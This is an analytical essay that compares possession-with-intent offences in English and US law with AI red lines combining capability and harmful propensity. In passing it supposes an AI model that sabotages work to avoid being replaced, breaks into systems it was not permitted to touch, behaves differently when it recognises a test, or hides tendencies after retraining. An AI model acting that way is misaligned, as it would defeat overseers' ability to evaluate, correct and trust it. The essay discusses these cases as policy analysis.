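# Possession-with-intent offences as a model for AI red lines that require both capability and harmful propensity

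## What a possession-with-intent offence is

A possession-with-intent offence requires both that a person possesses something and that they intend to do something harmful or unlawful with it. The standard example is possessing drugs with intent to supply them. The offence requires more than crimes that are complete as soon as someone knowingly holds a forbidden thing, but less than crimes that require the harm itself, such as an actual sale. It allows police to act before a sale and courts to treat a dealer more severely than a user who holds the same drug.

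People who set limits on artificial intelligence face a similar choice. They can draw the line at what an AI model is able to do, or only where the model is also inclined to do it. No published work appears to apply possession-with-intent offences directly to that choice, so each point of the analogy needs its own justification.

### One search, three possible charges

Suppose police in England stop a man and find 20 g of cannabis, weighing scales and a handwritten list of names in his bag. Prosecutors can consider three charges under the *Misuse of Drugs Act 1971*, the main British drugs statute.

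The least serious offence is simple possession, under section 5(2). The prosecution has to prove that the substance is cannabis and that the man knowingly had it in his custody or under his control. The first is usually easy to prove. According to *Drug Offences*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, an officer who knows the look, texture and smell of cannabis can identify it in a magistrates' court if nobody disputes the identification. The scales and the names add nothing to this charge, because his reason for having the cannabis is almost irrelevant. The exception is section 5(4), which gives a defence to someone who took possession of a drug to stop another person's offence, or to hand it to somebody entitled to have it, and who then got rid of it properly as soon as he could.

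Possession with intent to supply, under section 5(3), requires everything that simple possession requires, plus an intention to supply the cannabis to somebody else. The scales and the names now matter, because the Crown Prosecution Service counts scales and customer records among the facts from which a court may infer that intention. The records it describes show telephone numbers and quantities, though, so a bare list of names is weaker evidence. The intended supply must also be in the future. If the list shows who bought cannabis last month, the guidance points prosecutors to a charge of supplying instead. Cannabis is a Class B drug, the middle of three grades of harmfulness, and the maximum sentence rises from five years for possession to 14 years for possession with intent. The 14-year figure comes from Judiciary NI's *Possession of ‘Class B’ Drugs with Intent to Supply*, a sentencing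 guide for Northern Ireland.

To prove supply itself, under section 4(3), the prosecution must show that cannabis changed hands. Payment is unnecessary, since the Act defines supplying to include distributing. The man doesn't need to have any cannabis left when the police arrive, and the prosecution no longer has to show what he planned to do with the 20 g, so supply doesn't simply add a third element to the other two. Nothing in the bag proves a transfer, so the prosecution would need messages, surveillance or a buyer willing to testify.

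Section 4 also makes it an offence to offer to supply a drug. The Crown Prosecution Service advises that the offer alone is enough, so the prosecution need not prove that the defendant had any drugs, or even that he intended to produce them. English law can therefore punish someone who has no means of supplying a drug, but only if he has offered to. Someone who wants to sell cannabis, but has none and has said nothing, commits no offence under any of these provisions.

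### What it takes to possess something

Possession means knowingly controlling a thing, whether or not one is holding it. Lord Diplock's definition in *Director of Public Prosecutions v Brooks* (1974) covers whatever is "to one's knowledge, physically in one's custody or under one's physical control". *Drugs and the Criminal Law*, a note to Loveless, Allen and Derry's textbook, gives the example of a man who still possesses the drugs in his suitcase while a friend carries it upstairs.

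It is harder to say what knowledge possession requires. The judges in *Regina v Martindale* (1986) thought it obvious that a man does not possess cannabis that someone has slipped into his pocket without his knowledge. But Martindale had put the cannabis in his own wallet, knowing what it was. The court held that he still possessed it even if he had forgotten it, because possession does not "come and go as memory revives or fails".

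A defendant must know that he has the object containing the drugs, but he need not know that the drugs are there, as Loveless and colleagues summarise *Warner v Metropolitan Police Commissioner* (1968; law report republished by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2026). In that case, police stopped a van driver who had collected two parcels from a café, one holding scent bottles and the other 20,000 amphetamine tablets. He said that he had assumed both held scent. Lord Hope, quoted in Oxford University Press's *Misuse of Drugs Offences*, later divided possession into a physical element, which is custody or control, and a mental element, which is knowledge that the thing exists and that one has it. In his account, the prosecution need not prove that the defendant knew what kind of thing it was.

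A rule like that could catch many innocent couriers, so section 28 of the Act gives a defence to a defendant who neither knew nor suspected, nor had reason to suspect, that he had a controlled drug. On the section's wording, he has to prove this. The Court of Appeal followed that wording in *R v Lambert* (2000) and required proof on the balance of probabilities. On appeal, the House of Lords, then the highest court, reduced this to an evidential burden, which means the defendant must raise enough evidence to put the point in issue and the prosecution must then disprove it. The burden and standard of proof matter as much in these offences as the list of elements does.

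### The intention that goes beyond the act

Criminal lawyers divide an offence into a conduct element (*actus reus*) and a mental element (*mens rea*). The conduct element is usually something the accused did, but Loveless and colleagues point out that in possession offences it is a state of affairs. To prove this element in a drug case, the prosecution only has to show that the accused had the drug, not how he got it. The mental element is what he knew or intended at the time.

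Section 5(3) has two mental elements: the defendant must know about the thing in the bag and must intend to supply it. Lawyers call the second an ulterior intent, meaning an intention to do something further that need not happen for the offence to be committed. In *R v Heard* (2007), the trial judge distinguished offences of this type as those requiring an intention which "goes beyond the prohibited act".

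The further act therefore need never happen. If the man with the cannabis meant to sell it the next day, his offence was already complete when the police opened the bag, even though their arrival made the sale impossible. It would also have been complete if everyone on his list had given up cannabis. On the wording of the section, he would still be guilty if he changed his mind on the way to the first customer, because he had already possessed the drug while intending to sell it.

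Section 5(3) applies to anyone who has a controlled drug "in his possession, whether lawfully or not, with intent to supply it", where handing it over would breach the general ban on supply. The phrase "whether lawfully or not" is probably the most useful part of the section for the comparison with AI. A patient may lawfully hold a controlled drug on prescription, but if she decides to give some to a friend, she commits the offence without acquiring anything new. The sentencing guide from Judiciary NI covers a similar case. It treats a lawful prescription as a reason for a lighter sentence, not as a defence, when the patient shares the drug socially and for no gain.

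For some substances, Parliament has made possession a crime only when it is combined with intent to supply. The Home Secretary can place a new substance under temporary control for twelve months. Section 5(2A) of the *Misuse of Drugs Act 1971* then removes the offence of simple possession but leaves in force section 5(3), which prohibits possession with intent to supply. Possessing cannabis, by contrast, is an offence even without that intent, so a prosecutor who fails to prove intent to supply can still seek a conviction for simple possession.

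United States federal law has the same structure. 21 U.S.C. § 841(a)(1) makes it unlawful to "knowingly or intentionally" possess a controlled substance with intent to manufacture, distribute or dispense it. The Ninth Circuit's *Controlled Substance—Possession with Intent to Distribute*, a model jury instruction for the western states, lists two elements for the distribution version. The defendant must have knowingly possessed a controlled substance and intended to distribute it to another person. Any measurable amount is enough for a conviction, although the quantity can raise the maximum sentence. If the evidence of intent is doubtful, the defendant may be entitled to have the jury consider the lesser offence of simple possession under § 844(a).

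Neither country requires proof that the defendant was wicked or greedy. The American instruction covers a transfer made "with or without any financial interest". In *R v Maginnis* (1987), police found cannabis worth £500 in a car, and the driver explained that a friend had left it there and would be back to collect it. The House of Lords held that handing it back would be a supply, and restored his conviction. "Harmful purpose" is thus shorthand for what these statutes require, which is an intention to do a defined act that the legislature regards as harmful. The defendant's reasons have little bearing on guilt.

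*R v Goldsmith* (2024), in the Court of Appeal, raised the question of whether a court can separate possession from purpose as cleanly as the statute does. A woman was arrested with twenty small packages of crack cocaine weighing a total of 1.76 g. She had no cash on her and no messages about buying or selling on her phone. Doctors found her unfit to stand trial, so a jury had to decide only whether she had done "the act" charged. The trial judge told the jurors to consider possession, including whether she knew the drugs were there, and to leave intent to supply aside. Her counsel argued on appeal that this erased the difference between section 5(3) and section 5(2), and that juries routinely infer intent from outward facts such as quantity and messages. The Crown answered that intention is subjective, and that with no evidence of her state of mind the jury would be guessing. Anyone who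 tries to establish an AI model's purposes will face both arguments.

### The terms on the AI side

Capability is what an AI model can do when it, or someone using it, tries. A model that can find an unknown flaw in a hospital's network and write working code to exploit it has that capability even if nobody has ever asked it to do so.

Propensity is how likely a model is to act in a given way, in given circumstances, when it is able to. For example, if a model is instructed to test one computer, how often it breaks into a neighbouring computer that it has no permission to touch is evidence of its propensity to do so.

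A red line is a limit on AI systems that must not be crossed, or that triggers a fixed response if it is. An example is a rule that no AI system may copy itself to servers outside its operator's control. A capability threshold is narrower. It is a level of capability at which a developer or regulator requires safeguards or a halt. For example, a developer might promise to withhold any model that can guide a beginner through making a nerve agent, however well-behaved the model is, until specified protections are in place.

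A capability threshold resembles simple possession of cannabis, because having the means is enough to cross it. A rule that applies only after a model has broken into the hospital resembles supply, because the act must already have happened. The counterpart of section 5(3) would be a combined line, which a model crosses only when it has both a specified capability and a specified harmful propensity.

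Propensity corresponds only loosely to intent, though. An intention is what one person means to do with these particular 20 g on one occasion, while a propensity is a rate across many occasions. A man with a long record of dealing may be holding this bag for his own use, and someone with no record may intend to sell it. With AI, it is also unclear whether the possessor is the model or the company that built it, a question that doesn't arise with a bag of cannabis.

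### The question and three answers to it

Possession law suggests three positions on whether an AI red line should require capability, propensity or both. Under the first, a model crosses the line only when evidence shows both the capability and a harmful propensity, on the grounds that many dangerous abilities have good uses and most holders mean no harm. Under the second, capability alone crosses the line, on the grounds that purposes are hard to see and can change, while some harms are too large to risk a misjudgement. Under the third, regulators presume a harmful purpose once capability passes a set level, and the developer has to show that the model is safe. Australian drug law has a presumption of this kind for anyone who holds more than a set quantity. Section 2 of the British *Drugs Act 2005* provided for a similar one, although it does not appear in the text of section 5 as it stood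 in April 2024. Supporters of the three positions disagree partly about evidence, above all about whether tests can reveal a propensity in a model that may recognise a test and behave differently. They also disagree about how much innocent use a ban would prevent, whether it is worse to stop a harmless model or clear a dangerous one, and who should bear the consequences when the evidence is inconclusive. Under the first position, doubt about purpose favours the developer, under the third it counts against the developer, and under the second purpose is not considered.

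## How statutes tie a thing to a purpose

Section 5(3) of the *Misuse of Drugs Act 1971* ties a drug to a purpose directly, by requiring the prosecution to prove what the holder intended. Legislatures have used at least four other links: the object's design, the circumstances in which someone has it, a reasonable suspicion that the holder fails to dispel, and the lack of any peaceful reason for having it. An AI red line would need a different kind of evidence depending on which of these approaches it followed.

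### Proof of the purpose itself

The newest British example concerns knives. Section 28 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds a section 139AB to the *Criminal Justice Act 1988*, for England and Wales. It creates an offence of possessing a "relevant weapon" with intent "by means thereof" to do any of four things:

- use unlawful violence against another person
- make another person believe that they or anyone else will suffer unlawful violence
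- cause serious unlawful damage to property
- enable another person to do any of these.

The maximum sentence is seven years. It was four in the original bill, according to the government's knife crime factsheet, *Crime and Policing Bill* (2025).

The offence did not take effect when the Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, and the official text still marked it as prospective in late July. Ministers are starting the Act in stages. Mondaq's *Crime And Police Act 2026* (2026) reports that regulations made on 2 September bring sections 1 to 6 into force on 26 October. It is unclear whether section 28 has a start date.

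The government argues that the new offence fills a gap in existing law. Carrying a blade in public without good reason is already a crime, and so is threatening someone with it. A man who keeps a machete at home for an attack next week has done neither. The new offence applies in private as well as in public, and the factsheet says it is aimed at people who arm themselves for violence but are found by the police before they act. Because the definition of a relevant weapon covers almost anything with a blade or a sharp point, including an ordinary kitchen knife, the offence has to rely on purpose to distinguish offenders from other people who own knives.

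The words "by means thereof" require that a man intend violence with the knife he has. Someone who plans to punch a rival, and happens to have a filleting knife in his fishing bag, falls outside the section. The same point applies to an AI red line that requires both capability and propensity. Suppose testers find that a model can design a dangerous pathogen and that it also tends to lie about having finished its coding tasks. The capability and the bad propensity are unrelated. If the rule copied section 139AB, the model would cross the line only if it were inclined to use the biological capability harmfully.

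Because the knife offence is so new, the best guide to its wording is an older offence. Section 16 of the *Firearms Act 1968* makes it a crime, with a maximum of life imprisonment, to possess a firearm with intent "by means thereof" to endanger life. In *R v Bentham* (1973), the Court of Appeal held that this intention need not be immediate, and that a person who has a gun ready to use if the occasion arises has the necessary intent. A burglar who would much rather not fire his pistol, but means to shoot if the householder corners him, is therefore guilty even if the house turns out to be empty.

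Lawyers call this conditional intent, and most of the harmful tendencies people worry about in AI models are conditional too. For example, a model might sabotage its work only when it learns its operators plan to replace it. On the reasoning in *Bentham*, the condition would be no excuse. The likelihood of the condition arising would still matter, and a drafter would have to say which circumstances count. Almost any model might do something harmful in a strange enough situation, so a red line that counted every such situation would in effect test only for capability.

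The fourth purpose in section 139AB covers people who plan no violence of their own. A woman who keeps a machete under her bed so that her brother can use it on a rival commits the offence, even if he never collects it. The wording requires her to intend to enable the violence, so lending a carving knife to a brother with a bad temper would not be enough. It is less clear whether she commits the offence if she knows exactly what her brother plans and doesn't care either way. In *R v Maginnis*, the court held that a driver who meant only to return a friend's cannabis intended to supply it. That doesn't settle the question, because handing over the cannabis was itself the prohibited act, while handing over the machete is only a step towards somebody else's violence.

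A limb like this one would cover much of the AI misuse that people fear. A model that never attacks a network on its own initiative, but writes attack code for any user who says they plan to use it, is in the sister's position. A red line that requires both capability and harmful propensity would miss this model if it counted only harm the model initiates.

The *Model Penal Code* applies the idea to crime in general. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and academics, published it in 1962 as a text for state legislatures to copy. Under § 5.06, a person commits a misdemeanour by possessing an "instrument of crime" with the purpose of using it criminally. The instrument can be something specially made or adapted for criminal use. It can also be something that criminals commonly use, if the person has it in circumstances that do not rule out an unlawful purpose.

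Section 139AB specifies the harms but covers a wide class of objects. The Code covers every kind of criminal purpose, so it needs the definition of the object to exclude ordinary belongings. A man who plans to forge a cheque with a biro has a criminal purpose, but nobody would call the biro an instrument of crime. The Code's maximum sentence for a misdemeanour is one year, which makes sense for an offence that could be preparation for almost anything. Prosecutors do not always have to prove purpose, because another subsection presumes it when someone carries a weapon, with exceptions for the home, the workplace, licensed holders and sporting weapons.

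### Purpose read from design

Section 1 of the *Prevention of Crime Act 1953* prohibits having an offensive weapon in a public place without lawful authority or reasonable excuse. An offensive weapon is an article "made or adapted for use for causing injury to the person", or one that the person carrying it intends for that use, whether by himself or by someone else. The first part of the definition covers a flick knife, whose blade springs out of the handle at the press of a button and which has few uses for which another knife wouldn't do as well. A screwdriver can kill but is made for driving screws, so it counts as an offensive weapon only if the person carrying it intends it to be used to injure someone.

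In two 1983 cases, *Gibson v Wales* and *R v Simpson*, courts held that a flick knife is made for causing injury. The prosecution therefore has to prove that the defendant knowingly had the knife with him in a public place, but not what he planned to do with it. On the wording of the Act, the defendant has to prove a reasonable excuse. The Crown Prosecution Service notes that flick knives also fall under the *Restriction of Offensive Weapons Act 1959*, which bans them as a type.

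The prosecution has to prove that a man carrying an ordinary screwdriver meant to injure someone. A receipt for a day's carpentry might clear him, while a message to a friend might convict him. If he has ground the end to a spike for stabbing, he has adapted the screwdriver, so the prosecution can rely on the object itself and he would have to explain the spike.

*Ohlson v Hylton* (1975) shows how strictly courts have read the intention requirement. A carpenter going home with his tools got into a quarrel on an Underground train, took out a hammer and hit a man with it. The High Court held that this did not make the hammer an offensive weapon, because he had been carrying it for work and formed the intention to injure only after the quarrel began. The Act is aimed at people who go out equipped for violence, and the law of assault already covers those who grab whatever is within reach.

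But if the carpenter tended to reach for a hammer whenever a stranger shoved him, he had a harmful propensity all along. A regulator who tested an AI model by provoking it would be looking for this kind of propensity, which the court disregarded. Waiting for the intention to form would be too late with an AI system, because a model may face the same provocation in thousands of conversations at once.

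The 1953 definition also limits the new knife offence. Besides blades and points, section 139AB covers offensive weapons as the 1953 Act defines them. A crowbar has no blade and isn't made for hurting people, so it becomes a relevant weapon only if its holder intends to injure someone with it. A man who takes a crowbar out to smash shop windows intends serious damage to property, which is one of the four purposes, but he seems to fall outside the section because his crowbar isn't a relevant weapon. Prosecutors would have to use the *Criminal Damage Act 1971*, which has its own possession offence.

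Most general-purpose AI models resemble the screwdriver, since the skill of finding a flaw in a program is useful both for repairing it and for breaking in. A model trained further on ransomware so that it writes more on request looks like the sharpened screwdriver. Evidence of that training could partly replace evidence about the model's behaviour, although it would reveal more about the trainer's purposes than about the model.

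### Purpose shown by circumstances

Burglars use tools that builders also own, so burglary statutes can't rely much on a tool's design. New York's offence of possessing burglar's tools, section 140.35 of the state's *Penal Law*, first requires a tool "adapted, designed or commonly used" for forced entry, for theft by physical taking or for certain thefts of services. The prosecution must then show that the defendant had it "under circumstances evincing an intent to use" it in such an offence, or knowledge that someone else intends to do so. A crowbar in a roofer's van at noon meets only the first requirement, but the same crowbar behind a closed jeweller's at three in the morning, with gloves and a torch, may meet both.

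The New York offence is wider than section 139AB in one respect, because it refers to knowledge. The woman who knows what her brother plans, but is indifferent to it, would commit the offence by minding his crowbar in New York, because the prosecution would not have to show that she wanted to help. The offence is a class A misdemeanour, with a maximum sentence of 364 days.

England's equivalent is called going equipped. Under section 25 of the *Theft Act 1968*, a person commits an offence if he has with him, away from home, any article "for use in the course of or in connection with" a burglary or theft. The maximum sentence is three years. The section does not contain the word "intent", and courts have had to work out what "for use" requires. If the article was made or adapted for burglary or theft, section 25(3) treats that as evidence that he had it for such use, so the article's design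 is evidence rather than part of the offence.

The leading case is *R v Ellames* (1974). Ellames had a bag of masks, guns and other equipment from a robbery, and the evidence suggested he was trying to get rid of it afterwards. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction because "for use" refers to future use, and this robbery was over. The court added that the prosecution need not identify a particular burglary or theft. A general intention to use the article for some theft is enough, and the defendant may intend someone else to use it.

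Under *R v Hargreaves* (1985), a Court of Appeal decision, a defendant has an article for use in theft if he intends to use it when a suitable opportunity arises, even if he has no target or date in mind, but not if he has yet to decide whether he would use it. This is a fine distinction for a jury to draw, and it would be even harder to draw for an AI model. A model that breaks into a neighbouring computer in 3% of test runs hasn't obviously decided anything. Testers can report only the rate, and somebody would have to choose how high it must be to count as a purpose.

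*Ellames* is more helpful on targets. If a court can convict a man carrying a bag of masks without identifying an intended victim, a red line that combines capability and propensity need not specify a target either. It would be enough to show that a model tends to break into whatever systems it can reach.

Section 25 applies only away from home, so thieves can keep their tools at home without committing the offence. The *Fraud Act 2006* dropped that limit for fraud. Section 6 covers possession or control of any article for use in fraud, wherever it is, with a maximum sentence of five years. Section 8 extends "article" to programs and data held in electronic form.

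### Reasonable suspicion of a purpose

The *Explosive Substances Act 1883* offers two ways to prosecute someone for possessing the same explosives. Section 3 requires proof that he had them intending to endanger life or seriously damage property, or to enable someone else to do so. Section 4 requires only that he knowingly had them in circumstances that raise a reasonable suspicion that he did not have them for a lawful object. He is then guilty unless he can show that his object was lawful.

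*Regina -v- Kevin Anthony McLaughlin* (2019), a Belfast case that Judge McFarland tried without a jury, dealt with both sections. In November 2015, police searched the attic of a house with which McLaughlin had no connection. They found a large paper sack containing 695 rounds of ammunition, a rifle magazine, three mercury tilt switches, 3.5 g of propellant, detonators and improvised initiators. His palm print and fingerprint were on the sack, another palm print was inside one of the plastic bags in it, and DNA matching his was on the knot of a second bag. A receipt for a payment on his mother's life insurance was at the bottom. He gave no explanation to the police and no evidence at the trial.

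The judge, McFarland, was sure that McLaughlin had possessed everything in the sack. Any one of the four links might have an innocent explanation, but together they were too many for coincidence. The prints, the DNA and the receipt connected McLaughlin with the sack, but McFarland held that they were little evidence of what he meant to do with its contents. A quantity of commercial or military explosive might have been enough to infer an intention to endanger life, but this collection was modest. The tilt switches could have gone into a bomb under a car, but the items could equally have been used for hoaxes, decoys or propaganda. McFarland acquitted McLaughlin under section 3 and convicted him under section 4.

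The section 3 charge failed because that section names particular harms, and a realistic possibility of another purpose, such as a hoax or decoy, left the judge unsure, even if that purpose was also criminal. The same possibility did not help the defendant under section 4, where any unlawful object is enough. A combined line that named only one harmful propensity would have the same weakness as section 3. If it covered only attacks on power stations, evidence that a model might instead be inclined to run extortion schemes would count in the model's favour.

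A drawback of section 4 is that the prosecution never has to prove the defendant's purpose. The lawful object defence is meant to protect people who can explain their conduct, and it is broader than one might expect. In *Attorney General's Reference (No 2 of 1983)*, a shopkeeper whose premises had been attacked during riots made petrol bombs to drive off any further attack. The Court of Appeal held that defending himself, his family and his property against an imminent attack could be a lawful object, if he meant to use no more than reasonable force. His purpose was conditional, like the burglar's, but it depended on an attack by someone else.

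Section 57 of the *Terrorism Act 2000* applies the same method to any article. A person commits an offence by possessing an article in circumstances that give rise to a reasonable suspicion that they have it for a purpose connected with terrorism. It is a defence to prove that they had no such purpose, but under section 118 the defendant need only produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove the defence beyond reasonable doubt. The maximum sentence is 15 years in prison.

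When the object can be anything, the offence depends on the object's connection with the purpose, and the words "connected with" are loose. The Court of Appeal narrowed them in *R v Zafar* (2008), where the prosecution alleged that young men who had collected extremist material planned to train in Pakistan and then fight in Afghanistan. The court required a direct connection between the article and an act of terrorism. In effect, there had to be reason to suspect that the defendants intended the article itself to be used for terrorism. The court thereby added the "by means thereof" requirement that Parliament had left out. It quashed the convictions because the trial judge had not directed the jury on this requirement.

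Section 4 is probably the closest of these offences to the position many AI developers would be in under a presumption of harmful purpose. The evidence of what McLaughlin had was strong, but the evidence of what it was for was ambiguous, so the outcome depended on which side had to prove its purpose.

### No adequate peaceful justification

United States law on biological weapons goes further and allows a conviction without even a suspicion about the holder's plans. 18 U.S.C. § 175(a) makes it a crime to possess a biological agent, toxin or delivery system "for use as a weapon", with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. Congress added § 175(b) in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, shortly after the anthrax letters. That subsection prohibits knowingly possessing an agent, toxin or delivery system "of a type or in a quantity" that, in the circumstances, is not reasonably justified by a protective,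 research or other peaceful purpose, with a maximum sentence of ten years.

Under § 175(a), a prosecutor has to show what the holder wanted the agent for, although the statute makes this easier by defining use as a weapon to include possession for anything other than peaceful purposes. In 1995, before § 175(b) existed, a federal jury convicted two members of an anti-government group in Minnesota of possessing ricin, a poison extracted from castor beans, for use as a weapon. Under § 175(b), a prosecutor has to show only that the holder knew what he had and that no peaceful purpose could reasonably account for that agent, in that amount, in that place. The subsection excludes agents and toxins that nobody has extracted from their natural source, such as the ricin in castor beans growing in a garden.

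The test depends heavily on who decides what is reasonable. In 2004, federal agents investigated Steve Kurtz, an art professor in Buffalo, New York, after emergency workers saw laboratory equipment and bacterial cultures in his home. He used them in exhibitions about biotechnology. The investigation began under the biological weapons law, but the grand jury indicted him only for mail and wire fraud, over how he had obtained the bacteria, and a judge dismissed that indictment in 2008. No court ruled on whether art justified the cultures. Kurtz still spent four years under investigation or indictment, which suggests that a justification test can harm people whose purposes are peaceful but unusual.

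An AI rule modelled on § 175(b) would be based on a model's capabilities and the setting in which a company deploys it. A model able to give detailed instructions for making a virus more transmissible might be justified in a secure vaccine laboratory but not in a shopping assistant. The rule's main attraction is that nobody would have to measure the model's propensities. For the same reason, it wouldn't be a true combined line. It would be closer to a capability threshold with an exception for good reasons.

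### What the prosecution must prove

Maximum sentences vary more with the danger of the object than with what the prosecution must prove about purpose. A person reasonably suspected of having explosives for an unlawful purpose faces a higher maximum than someone proved to be carrying a knife for an attack. The maximum is only sometimes lower when the offence is easier to prove. It drops from life under § 175(a) to ten years under § 175(b). Explosives offences had a similar gap, between life and 14 years, until the *Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015* raised the maximum under section 4 to life. Under the *Prevention of Crime Act 1953*, the maximum is four years whether the prosecution relies on the design of the weapon, as with a flick knife, or on the carrier's intentions, as with a screwdriver.

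| Link between thing and purpose | Offence | What the prosecution must prove | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proven purpose | Section 139AB, *Criminal Justice Act 1988* | Possession of a relevant weapon, and intent to use it for one of four purposes | 7 years |
| Proven purpose | *Model Penal Code* § 5.06 | Possession of an instrument of crime, and a purpose of using it criminally (presumed for some weapons) | 1 year |
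| Design | *Prevention of Crime Act 1953*, article made or adapted to injure | Having the article in a public place; the defendant must prove any excuse | 4 years |
| Design absent | *Prevention of Crime Act 1953*, other articles | Having the article in a public place, and intent to injure with it | 4 years |
| Circumstances | New York *Penal Law* § 140.35 | Possession of a suitable tool, in circumstances showing intent to use it or knowledge that another person intends to | 364 days |
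| Circumstances | Section 25, *Theft Act 1968* | Having an article away from home for use in some future burglary or theft | 3 years |
| Proven purpose | Section 3, *Explosive Substances Act 1883* | Possession of explosives, and intent to endanger life or seriously damage property, or to enable another to | Life |
| Reasonable suspicion | Section 4, *Explosive Substances Act 1883* | Knowing possession, in circumstances that raise a reasonable suspicion of an unlawful object; the defendant must show a lawful one | Life (14 years before 2015) |
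| Reasonable suspicion | Section 57, *Terrorism Act 2000* | Possession of any article, in circumstances that raise a reasonable suspicion of a terrorist purpose; the prosecution must disprove an innocent purpose if the defendant raises evidence of one | 15 years |
| Proven purpose | 18 U.S.C. § 175(a) | Knowing possession of a biological agent, toxin or delivery system for use as a weapon | Life |
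| No peaceful justification | 18 U.S.C. § 175(b) | Knowing possession of a type or quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies | 10 years |

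## The case for requiring proof of a harmful purpose

Purpose is usually the hardest thing for a prosecutor to prove. Lawyers who would still require proof of it argue that a law without that requirement mostly punishes people who were never going to hurt anyone and gives the police a reason to search almost everybody. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reasons similarly when it argues that a very capable model is low-risk partly because it has no harmful goals.

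### Most holders harm no one

Suppose that 10,000 people in a city carry folding knives and 50 of them mean to stab someone. A ban on carrying the knives would make all 10,000 criminals, while an offence that requires a harmful purpose would cover only the 50. Because purpose is hard to prove, perhaps only 20 of those 50 would go to prison. The numbers are invented, but anyone who prefers the second law has to accept some version of this trade, in which 30 dangerous people stay free so that the state leaves 9,950 harmless people alone.

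Andrew Ashworth, an Oxford criminal lawyer, thinks the ban is also unfair to the 9,950. He starts from three principles of the common law in *The Diffusion of Criminal Responsibility* (2017): people are responsible for what they do, not for failing to stop others; when an informed adult of sound mind chooses to act, nobody else caused that act; and there should be no crime without fault. He argues that many possession offences violate all three if they require no intention to commit a further crime. A man who keeps a pistol in a drawer has hurt nobody, and if a burglar steals it and shoots someone, the burglar chose to do so.

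Ashworth does not call offences unfair if they require proof of a further intention, because that proof satisfies at least the principle about fault. He also exempts offences aimed at people who fail to keep a dangerous object safe. A company that lets thieves copy a dangerous AI model might deserve blame for that kind of failure, whatever it or the model intended.

Without a fault requirement, people can be convicted of possessing something they believed was lawful, as English firearms law shows. In *R v Howells* (1977), the defendant believed that his revolver was an antique, which he could lawfully have kept. It was a modern reproduction, and the Court of Appeal held that his honest mistake was no defence. Moderate fines were not unusual for such offences at the time, but Parliament has since set a minimum sentence of five years for handguns and several other prohibited weapons. Judges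 can go below it only in exceptional circumstances.

Douglas Husak, a philosopher at Rutgers University, asks what the state must show before it punishes somebody for creating a risk. His book *Overcriminalization* (2008) defends what Green, in *Is There Too Much Criminal Law?*, calls a "minimalist" conception of criminal law, and he had already used guns and drugs as test cases in an article of 2004. Two of his conditions bear on possession:

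- The holder must be culpable with respect to the eventual harm, and not merely for having the object.
- The state may not ban conduct because it risks some harm unless it could also punish a person who caused that harm directly and on purpose.

The first condition protects a man who keeps a rifle for hunting deer, because he is not to blame for any future shooting. The second may protect a woman who holds cocaine for her own use. If the law doesn't punish people for deliberately damaging their own health, it can't punish her for risking hers. Neither condition protects someone who has a rifle and means to shoot his neighbour.

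Protecting harmless holders is a weaker reason to require proof of a harmful purpose when a single missed offender can do enormous damage. Thirty knife attackers at large would do serious harm, but one person with a stolen sample of smallpox could do far more.

### Police discretion

In *Policing Possession*, Markus Dubber (2001) was more concerned with how the police use possession offences than with whether convictions are fair. He counted at least 153 such offences in New York law. In 1998, one in five prison or jail sentences in the state was for possession, and drug possession alone led to more than 1.2 million arrests across the country.

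Dubber argues that possession has replaced vagrancy as the offence police use against people they regard as dangerous. Vagrancy laws made it a crime to be idle and homeless, which let officers remove almost anyone from the street, until the Supreme Court struck down a typical one in *Papachristou v. City of Jacksonville* (1972). He says possession is just as easy to detect and prove, but carries much longer sentences and has so far survived constitutional challenge.

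Requiring proof of purpose only partly solves this problem. It makes conviction harder, but an officer can still stop and search people on suspicion of possession. A purpose offence can also be a convenient substitute for the crime somebody actually committed. Dubber's example is Charles Apprendi, who fired several shots into the home of a black family in New Jersey and was sentenced on three counts of possession, two of them for possessing a firearm for an unlawful purpose.

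The later history of that case better supports the purpose requirement. The trial judge found, on the balance of probabilities, that Apprendi had acted with a purpose to intimidate because of race, and sentenced him to 12 years, two more than the ordinary maximum. The Supreme Court reversed in *Apprendi v. New Jersey* (2000). It held that the prosecution must prove to a jury, beyond reasonable doubt, any fact other than a previous conviction that raises the maximum sentence. That includes a defendant's purpose.

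A loosely worded AI rule would give the regulator the same kind of discretion. Almost any general-purpose model can help with a cyberattack to some degree. If a rule prohibited every model "able to assist" one, nearly all developers would break it, and the regulator could choose which to pursue.

### The holder may change his mind

Someone who owns a knife and has no plan to attack anyone would have to decide to attack, and then decide to go through with it when the moment comes. Someone who already intends an attack has only the second decision left. If the law should not punish people for choices they haven't made, a possession offence that requires intent is better than one that doesn't.

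However, the argument also counts against offences that require intent. *Risk and Inchoate Crimes* (2011) applies it to all inchoate crimes, which punish a step towards some later wrong. A person who intends to do something tomorrow can still drop the plan. Every intention about the future depends on conditions, and circumstances may make the act more or less blameworthy than it looked beforehand. People also waver, and it is unclear how long they must hold an intention before it counts. The chapter concludes that inchoate crimes are not culpable and do not deserve punishment. On that view, possession with intent to supply is no easier to justify than simple possession.

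Anyone who wants to keep the intent offence has to treat this as a matter of degree. A dealer on his way to a customer may turn back, but he has already decided to supply the drug, which most people carrying one never consider. The law could also reward him for turning back. The *Model Penal Code* gives a defence to an attempted crime if the person completely and voluntarily abandons it. Section 5(3) of the *Misuse of Drugs Act 1971* has no such defence, and adding one would answer much of the objection.

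With an AI model, the developer has the chance to reconsider. The model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, stay the same until somebody retrains it, so a tendency that testers find will persist until then, although different instructions may bring it out or suppress it. Under a combined line, a developer could bring the model back within the limit by retraining it to remove the harmful propensity while keeping the useful capability. Under a pure capability threshold, the retrained model would still be over the line. The risk is that retraining teaches the model only to hide the tendency in tests.

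### Is possession something a person does?

Dubber says that possession offences break virtually every cherished principle of criminal law, including the principle that the state may punish people only for what they do or fail to do, not for what they are. In *Robinson v. California* (1962), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to be addicted to narcotics. Having a gun in a drawer also looks like a condition rather than an action, since the owner still has it while he is asleep.

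Gideon Yaffe, a philosopher of law at Yale, accepts the principle but denies that possession breaks it. *In Defense of Criminal Possession* (2016) argues that punishing someone for possession typically means punishing him for "omitting to dispossess". The gun owner knows about the gun, could get rid of it, and doesn't. Yaffe holds that vagrancy is different and still should not be punished. He also excludes people who have a thing only while disposing of it, such as a mother taking her son's heroin to the police.

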